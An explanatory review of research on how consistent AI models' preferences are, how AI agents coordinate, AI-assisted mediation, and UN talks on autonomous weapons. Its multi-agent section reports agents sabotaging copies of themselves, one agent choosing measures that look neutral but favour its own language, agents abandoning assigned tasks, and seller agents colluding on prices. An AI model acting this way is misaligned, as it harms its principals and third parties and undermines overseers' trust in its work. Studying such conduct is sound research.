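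They then looked for a utility function that would explain the percentages. They assumed that each outcome's score varies from question to question around an average μ, with a typical spread σ, and that the model picks whichever outcome scores higher at the time. The chance that it picks x over y is then Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages are 2 and 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84 percent. A computer adjusted the averages and spreads to bring the predicted percentages as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then checked the result against choices they had not used in the fitting.

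Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the researchers drew sets of three outcomes at random, the chance that a set was circular fell below 1 percent for the largest models. Random answers would make a quarter of such sets circular, because three comparisons can turn out in eight equally likely ways and two of those are circular.

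The larger models also handled gambles more consistently. An agent that maximizes expected utility should score a 50-50 gamble between two outcomes at the midpoint of their individual scores. The gap between that midpoint and the model's actual score shrank as models became more capable.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how a question was presented made little difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models they checked most closely. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, renamed the options, and placed the questions within a long software task. The scores from the different versions were strongly correlated.

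The models were less consistent when they could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their own highest-scoring option only a little over 60 percent of the time.

Consistent preferences can also be alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models' scores were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data, but this similarity is a measure of agreement between models rather than consistency within a single model.

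### Seven versions of one statement

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that these results show stable values. They argue that almost any fixed list of choices can be summarized with scores, so a better test is whether the scores still fit the model's choices when the options change slightly. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

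One test of consistency takes statements from *Utility Engineering* and turns each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, might begin with one that barely works and end with an excellent one. The model compares each version with the same unrelated statement, such as receiving a horse. If it chooses the middle generator over the horse in 10 of 20 trials, it should choose the next better generator in at least 10 of 20. If it chooses the better generator only 9 times, the whole ladder fails against that statement.

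The experiment tested each model on all 3,000 combinations of 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials for each pair of statements. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which each better version did at least as well as the one before it. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
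| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved consistency in five of the six cases, most of all in the three GPT models. Larger models were not always more consistent. Mini did better than the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning, and Ministral 3B, a very small model with no reasoning mode, scored 58.2 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones, as companies do, may make the small models' preferences more consistent.

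The models' failures did not come from misreading the ladders. When GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning directly compared two versions of a generator from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.4 percent of the time. Still, an unrelated alternative sometimes led it to choose the better generator less often.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on a six-step ladder counts as a failure. A model that slipped at one step in twelve, independently each time, would pass only about 59 percent of the combinations (11/12 to the sixth power), which is close to the average across all the models tested. A score of 59 percent therefore does not mean that a model's preferences are wrong 41 percent of the time.

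The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that chose the horse every time, whatever the generator was like, would pass. That choice is not necessarily a mistake, since some things are better than any generator, but the possibility makes a high score harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table and also the flattest responses. With reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58 percent of the combinations, the lowest figure for any model. Reasoning also made clear trends less common in all three GPT models, so part of their improvement may come from responding less to the ladders.

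With reasoning on, the models passed 89 percent of the combinations about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training data. If so, that would be evidence against the hope that AI can avoid human disagreements. However, the comparison is based on only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

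### How both results can be true

A model can fail on a ladder by having circular preferences. For example, it might choose the middle generator over the horse, the horse over the better generator, and the better generator over the middle one. Mazeika and colleagues hardly ever found circular preferences in the largest models.

They looked at different sets of three outcomes, however. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid strikes will usually be far apart in value. If a model's scores vary by about 1 point from one question to the next, it will almost never produce a circle among outcomes worth 0, 10 and 20 points. Among outcomes worth 0, 0.1 and 0.2 points, it would produce one nearly a quarter of the time if it answered each question once. Every ladder contains outcomes this close in value, so ladders reveal inconsistencies that random sets mostly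 miss.

A model can therefore have clear priorities and still be unreliable about small changes. It could refuse to trade its country's safety for something trivial, yet reject an improved offer after accepting a worse one. Negotiators spend much of their time on small changes, such as whether inspectors should come every five months or every six.

The two studies conflict on whether consistency grows with model size. *Utility Engineering* included many small models from 2023 and 2024 that were weak at almost everything, so some of its trend may reflect whether the models understood the questions. Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models, and even the smallest could mostly tell the better version of a statement from the worse.

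### When the order of the options decides

Both studies averaged over the order in which the two options appeared. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined what such averages hide. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a breach of a different moral principle, and asked which was worse. The seven principles included loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. The stories came in six sets, from more to less severe, and the researchers ran each set on each model in two orders, for 60 tests in all.

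In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, meaning that it chose the higher-ranked principle more than half the time on every pair. The model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only 8 tests, 6 of which were of GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

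When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results across tests, four of the five models now had a clear ranking of moral breaches, each with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. A reader who saw only the averages would credit these three models with a stable moral outlook that they did not show in any single test.

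Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B", and some models then always give the same letter. Averaging converts those answers to an even split, which is a fair way to record indifference. It also improved the fit of their utility functions, which would be surprising if it were only hiding mistakes.

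Indifference could also explain some of the most dramatic results in the moral test. Suppose that in every pair, the story about harm comes before the one about unfairness, and unfairness comes before disloyalty. A model that always picks the first story will appear to rank harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, with no contradictions. Swapping the stories will reverse that ranking. One of Grok's rankings did almost reverse in this way. If Grok was indifferent, its original ranking was not evidence of its values, and an official who asked it only once would have received a confident answer that depended on the order of the stories.

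Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and measured the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of each answer. The models might be more consistent with reasoning turned on, as most were on the ladders.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) develops another explanation, that a single model has several consistent rankings and switches between them. The model would then resemble the three states whose votes on a ban, licences and no rules formed a circle.

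Researchers can test whether switching between rankings explains a model's circular preferences. Any single ranking can include at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If a model only switches between rankings, the percentages of the time it makes each of these choices cannot add up to more than 200. A model that made each choice 90 percent of the time would reach 270, which switching could not produce. Wasson and colleagues applied a test of this kind, and only 13 of their 60 sets of choices passed. Switching may explain some circular preferences, but it does not explain most of the moral choices in their study.

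### Whether mistakes follow a pattern

A model that gives different answers to the same question might still be dangerous if its mistakes all served the same harmful goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2023 that this was unlikely, because more intelligent things tend to be less coherent. People, for instance, are intelligent but often undermine their own plans.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning for their opinions, without telling them his theory. Four listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Nobody produced both rankings. In every category, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent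 with the other group. AI models also ranked as much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It measured six people's impressions of coherence, and those six disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein himself also pointed out that a clever entity may seem incoherent just because its plans are harder to understand. For example, a crow might be as single-minded as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can follow fewer of its reasons.

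In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured the consistency of AI models rather than relying on opinions. They ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

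Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. Model X answers 102 half the time and 104 the other half. Its average is 103, so its squared bias is 9, and its answers are always 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. Model Y answers 98 half the time and 104 the other half. Its average is 101, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9. Both models have a total error of 10. Error-incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance, so it is 0.1 for X, which always errs in the same direction, and 0.9 for Y, which is erratic.

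The distinction matters because a user can correct the two models in different ways. Averaging nine independent answers divides the variance by nine, which cuts Y's error from 10 to 2 but X's only to about 9.1. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with a real model that averaging reduces variance in this way. They add that averaging is often impractical for an AI agent that acts in the world, because the agent can't undo its first attempt.

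Their clearest finding is that the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The pattern also appeared when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though the two were about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer could explain only part of it.

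This seems to contradict the ladders, where reasoning usually made models more consistent, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared attempts that happened to run long with shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

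Model size had no consistent effect on how erratic errors were. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made less erratic errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

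Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which would show up as bias.

### The dispute over the measure

The blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with whether an AI pursues a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, yet it would hardly ever go wrong and could be superb at achieving its goals. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

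Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program but thought the first model would still be reassuring. He replied that if it ever pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, it would probably not pursue that goal for long or in another run. He also said that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent its successes are.

That reply holds only if errors on exam questions and programming tasks resemble the choice of a harmful goal, which the experiments do not test. The experiments also compare separate runs, and one of the researchers acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single run point in the same direction. An agent might choose a different harmful goal each time it starts but pursue that goal for the whole run, and one such run could cause a disaster.

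RobertM also disputes the claims about size, saying that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three main settings. But one of those two was the survey of his acquaintances, and the other used small models trained on an artificial task. The third setting, the only one with ordinary language models, gave mixed results. The evidence suggests that making models larger will not reliably make their errors more systematic, but it only weakly supports the idea that intelligence makes an agent less coherent.

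Other critics say that the measure counts at least three kinds of failure as incoherence, each with its own causes and remedies (*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, 2026). After the criticism, the researchers revised their blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the original that he called sloppy. In the current version of the paper, "error-incoherence" replaces "incoherence" in most places.

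### Giving people and models the same task

None of the results so far show whether models are more consistent than people. The models' pass rate on the ladders was 59 percent, but no people took that test, and they might have done worse. Mazeika and colleagues also tested only models, as did Hägele and colleagues.

The best direct comparisons come from experiments in which people and models divide a budget between goods. Suppose apples cost €1 and loaves cost €2. A shopper with €10 buys two apples and four loaves, although four apples and two loaves would have cost only €8. Then the prices swap, and the shopper spends €10 on four apples and two loaves, although two apples and four loaves would now have cost only €8. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no utility function can explain both purchases, because the shopper chose each basket when the other was cheaper.

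Economists score the size of such contradictions from 0 to 1, where 1 means there are none. The shopper scores 0.8, because the contradiction would disappear if each budget counted as 20 percent smaller. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tasks of this kind, with choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the model's average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

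That is an impressive score for an old model, but the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left few chances for a contradiction. A high score also does not require much thought, since a one-line program that always spent half its money on each good would score a perfect 1.

Later comparisons were less one-sided. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with people using the same score, and found that whether a model was more consistent than people depended on the model and the type of decision. Qwen was more consistent than people in decisions about sharing money, while Llama was less consistent than people in decisions about risk. The other two models scored higher than both Qwen and Llama.

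People are rarely completely consistent over many choices. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 budget decisions, and only 20 of them (13 percent) avoided every contradiction. Comparing that percentage with GPT-3.5's 0.997 would be misleading, because the percentage counts only perfect records, while 0.997 is a score on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty decisions form 1,225 pairs, and a contradiction in any one pair rules out a perfect record. Someone who made a single small slip could still score 0.99.

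It is even harder to say how often people have circular preferences. In the classic 1969 study, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students gambles in which the prize fell slightly each time the chance of winning rose slightly. Some students ignored the small differences in the odds and took the larger prize whenever two gambles were close together. But when the gambles were far apart, they noticed the odds and chose the safer one, which made their preferences circular. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the study does not give a rate for people in general. Wasson and colleagues cite later research that found no circular preferences in human choices after allowing for ordinary random variation.

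*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models for circular choices between gambles. It found a few, all in versions with extra training to chat or follow instructions and none in the basic versions. This extra training may therefore make a model's choices slightly less consistent, but a few cases in one family of models are weak evidence.

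People's moral choices may look more consistent than models' because researchers measure the two differently. Wasson and colleagues adapted their stories from a study of human participants, whose moral choices fit consistent rankings. Researchers have to combine many answers from a person to estimate how often that person would choose each option, but they can read a model's probabilities from a single question. When Wasson and colleagues combined the models' answers, four of the five models looked consistent too, and they put the same principles first and last as most people did. Human moral judgements can also change with the order of the options. A fair test would combine people's and models' answers in the same way, and no such comparison exists yet.

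Tests of newer models have not filled this gap. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 8,807 sets of options and found that DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of a consistent agent than Luna's were. This result does not show how either model compares with a person.

Models do have one practical advantage. A user can put the same question to a model hundreds of times, in both orders, without showing it its earlier answers. Averaging the answers can then remove much of the inconsistency across runs and wording, which is hard to do with a human official. It does not remove inconsistency across situations, since the models failed on the ladders even after the researchers pooled 20 answers to each question.

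A model's consistency also depends on the role a user gives it. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices substantially less consistent. A government using a model as a negotiator would have to give it a similar role, so tests of models without assigned roles may overstate how consistent the negotiator would be.

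## Whether AI agents coordinate well and can help people agree

A government that used a model as its negotiator would also have to consider how the model dealt with other agents. Consistent agents can still coordinate badly, as two consistent governments can end up in a race. Sotala and Bostrom expected copies of one mind to work together well, and companies now run enough copies of a single model at once to test this.

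### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of groups built on the company's own models. In one, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each in an assigned part of the code. When both ran on the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21.

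The group also used more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), 27 million compared with 6.5 million for the lone agents. It still found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of those flaws were outside the parts of the code that the lone agents had to search. Within those parts, the group and the lone agents found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere. Cooperation may also have helped, since the agents built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

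In that task, an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Agents did worse when they depended on each other. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a computer game, and all the games were bad, even when one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the tasks. Agents built on two older models often abandoned their changes because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work.

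Groups of agents also made poor use of what their members knew, a weakness human groups share. In another test, four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew pointed to the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of the Mythos 5 model did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent.

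Another problem is that copies tend to do the same thing at once. When 30 agents began work on a game together, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment. Hanson's two copies that both rush to the same dam would fail similarly.

Some groups coordinated well at other people's expense. When three to eight agents played competing sellers with a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices by watching public listings. Large groups of agents have also coordinated without authorisation outside such tests, as in the 2026 attack that Amodei cited as a reason to slow down.

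Copies of one model do not necessarily share a goal. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not mention the other copies in the instructions. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the two oldest models, most runs ended by force or did not end at all.

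In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest between the languages. One agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their assigned tasks. This was better than sabotage, but a government might not want a negotiator that abandons its instructions to avoid conflict.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

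In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game much like Barrett and Dannenberg's, with a known threshold. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed fewer than 120 units in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). That is more than 20 when p is below 50 percent, so a group maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing when p is below 50 percent and exactly 120 units when p is above it. The table shows how groups of six copies did in 110 games per model, with p ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The best possible average payoff was 25.5 units.

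| Model | Groups that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |

Grok's groups always succeeded but kept contributing long after reaching the target. Qwen's players usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last round, so they almost always fell just short of the target.

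In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. Three of the models did much better than the human groups at high risk, but they also paid to reach the target at 10 percent, when it is not worth reaching. Four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which choice paid more, three models mostly answered correctly, but their contributions hardly changed.

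This looks more like a habit of contributing an equal share than a judgement about the danger. Governments would presumably tell their agents to serve the national interest, which could change the habit. When told that only its own payoff mattered, Luna contributed about 8 units at a 10 percent risk and 20 at a 90 percent risk. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk, but still gave their full share at 10 percent.

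Models also differ from people in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 percent of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most models cooperated more than people did in both cases. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human studies, in which people typically cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

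AI agents that tend to cooperate may still get a poor result as a group. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of agents in a 2024 test called GovSim failed to preserve a shared renewable resource.

### Same-model and mixed groups

In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups made up of a single model did very well or very badly, depending on the model. Mixing models could make a successful group fail. All-Gemini groups never failed, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini players contribute 100 units between them, and a Qwen player that skips the last round contributes 18, so the total of 118 falls short of the target.

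Mixing models could also help a group that did poorly on its own. One Grok player contributed so much more than its share that a group with five Qwen players reached the target in most games. But some of the other models contributed less when they played with Grok. Luna, for example, contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players.

Other research suggests that how much AI agents cooperate depends heavily on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or generation did. Copies of the same model behave very similarly. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), at least 92 percent of the agents built on each of three models followed the same type of cooperative strategy, whereas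 human populations are more varied.

Two governments would probably use models from different companies. Each could find in tests that its model cooperates reliably with copies of itself, but the talks could still fail because the two models behave differently.

### Reaching a decision and signalling intentions

AI agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting preferences. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number that no agent had any reason to prefer. The groups did not reliably agree, and larger groups did worse. They mostly failed by stalling or running out of time. The tests covered models of different sizes, but according to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), at least some of the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

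Competing incentives make agreement harder. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents built on open-source models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 percent. The 2,160 games include some in which the agents could not communicate.

Better rules for communication may help agents coordinate, as they do for people. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab based on a fishing game that human teams have played for decades. Six identical agents, each trying to catch as much as possible, fished the same waters for 35 rounds. In one version, they told each other their decisions and reasons. In the other, they also sent conditional signals, such as "I will fish less if others do too." Software combined these signals and passed the result to each agent before its next decision.

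Both groups of agents overfished at first and cut the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The agents with signals then held back together and the stock recovered to 701, while those without signals held back at different times and their stock stayed at around 29. The agents with signals also earned more, $44,100 compared with $25,324. Human teams usually destroyed the stock within five or six rounds and never restored it.

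The earlier paper on the method, *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), had more modest results. In a test of 12 agents over eight seasons with an older model, the signals only delayed the collapse of the stock. In a separate test, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a film, and the signals raised the share that agreed from at most 35 percent to between 70 and 75 percent.

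These signals are not binding. An agent could promise to hold back if others did, then fish as much as it liked. Chopra and colleagues assume that no agent does this. The signals are therefore most useful in an assurance game, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents would need the kind of commitment that Tennenholtz's programs provide, or that Dai hoped to get by merging utility functions.

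### Wording that citizens can share

AI might help people agree even if AI agents have trouble agreeing with each other. In the best-known test, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and put forward the drafts that did best in a simulated election. The participants ranked these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

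In 75 groups, a sixth participant acted as mediator and also wrote a statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals.

The discussions also changed some minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read each other's opinions.

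The machine may not have been the only cause of the convergence, because opinions also seemed to converge when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. The effect also varied by issue. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

### Hostile groups

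*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project that used related methods with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war, from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint one. Software picked out responses with support on every side, and a language model turned them into short statements for a final vote.

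All ten published joint statements won at least 84 percent support in each of the three groups. The participants' first demand to world leaders was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Their second was recognition of both sides' trauma, which fits Ginges and colleagues' finding that symbolic gestures can matter more than money.

However, these participants had chosen to work for peace, whereas the people in Ginges and colleagues' experiments all opposed compromise. Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. For example, nearly everyone can support an international fund for a lasting solution when the proposal doesn't specify who will pay for it.

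*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediation in a setting closer to bargaining. Participants argued out a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that it helped people find deals better for both sides was weak.

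### Why states are a harder case

A citizen gives up nothing by endorsing a statement, and agreeing on wording would not change the incentives that make State A and State B race. A group statement can also succeed even if one member in five dislikes it, but a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreeing on a text from resolving a conflict, which may depend more on trust and empathy. Participants in the Habermas Machine study never spoke to each other, which may have made them more candid but gave them little chance to build trust.

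A mediator could be more useful in helping states find a bargain. In the earlier example where a freeze suited State A better, State B would accept the freeze if paid a little more than 0.4, and State A would gain from it if it paid less than 2.8. If both told a mediator their limits in confidence, it could propose 1.6, halfway between them. But a biased mediator could propose 0.5 or 2.7, and both states would still do better to accept than to race, so their acceptance would not show that the mediator had been fair.

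Each state would also have to trust the mediator to keep that state's limit secret from the other. That would be difficult if an American or Chinese company had built the model. A security specialist quoted in Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир* (2026), a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, warns that AI systems used in diplomacy are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Even a trustworthy system needs a rule for weighing one side's wishes against the other's. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites critics who argue that such design choices are never neutral.

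*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. In a dispute about AI, an AI mediator might therefore discourage the more sceptical side from taking part.

So far, diplomats mostly describe AI as an assistant to one side. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that AI could draft a diplomatic agreement and suggest how to make it better reflect Russia's position, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. If every government had such an assistant, each might argue its case better without getting closer to a deal.

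Konya and colleagues' project suggests how rivals could come to trust a shared AI system. Representatives of both sides reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the results, and the participants voted on the final wording without AI involvement. States could check a draft treaty in the same way, but they would find it much harder to check what an AI mediator had done with their secrets.

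## What blocked and what allowed agreement in international talks on AI

Diplomats can agree on a difficult text without an AI mediator. On 4 September 2026, government experts in Geneva adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus, and Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel welcomed it. Eleven weeks later, the same governments could not agree to start turning it into a treaty.

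Both meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The need for consensus did not stop them from banning lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used one on a battlefield. But armies gave up little under that ban, whereas many now expect autonomous drones to be central to future wars.

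### A text that left out the hardest question

In 2023 the members asked the experts to draw up the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty or something weaker. The experts met for 30 days over three years. A week after they finished, governments commented on the result at a preparatory meeting. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript from the United Nations, records their comments.

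The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, something the American delegate said they had long been unable to do. They also agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that control and human judgement are needed to comply with those laws, and that people remain accountable for what the weapons do. Governments still have no treaty, even though they now largely agree on what this kind of AI is. Nagar and Eaves argue that governments struggle to coordinate on AI because they do not agree on what it is.

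This was the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, in which people accept the same text for different reasons. Russia could accept the report because it thinks existing law is enough, and Austria could accept it as the basis for new law.

The experts reached consensus by cutting the text, as Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict. Brazil complained that every earlier draft had called for the weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, but the final report did not. Ireland regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on legal reviews of modified weapons. According to Austria, a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

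### What the two sides wanted

Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people.

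The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report, gives the reasons from an American working paper of 4 November. The United States argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. In its view, nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

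Russia had made a similar case in September. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons, and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control them. India said countries live in "different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Most of these are claims about what autonomous weapons will do, so evidence could in principle test them. Someone could compare how many civilians die in strikes with and without a person choosing the target. But the evidence would bear on only part of the proposal. Finding that autonomous weapons are very accurate would not affect the case for banning unpredictable ones, because accurate weapons would be predictable and so fall outside that ban. The Red Cross's proposal to ban all autonomous weapons that target people would also cover accurate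 weapons, but some of its support rests on a value that does not depend on accuracy. Egypt's representative, for example, said in 2023 that an algorithm must never be in full control of a decision to kill.

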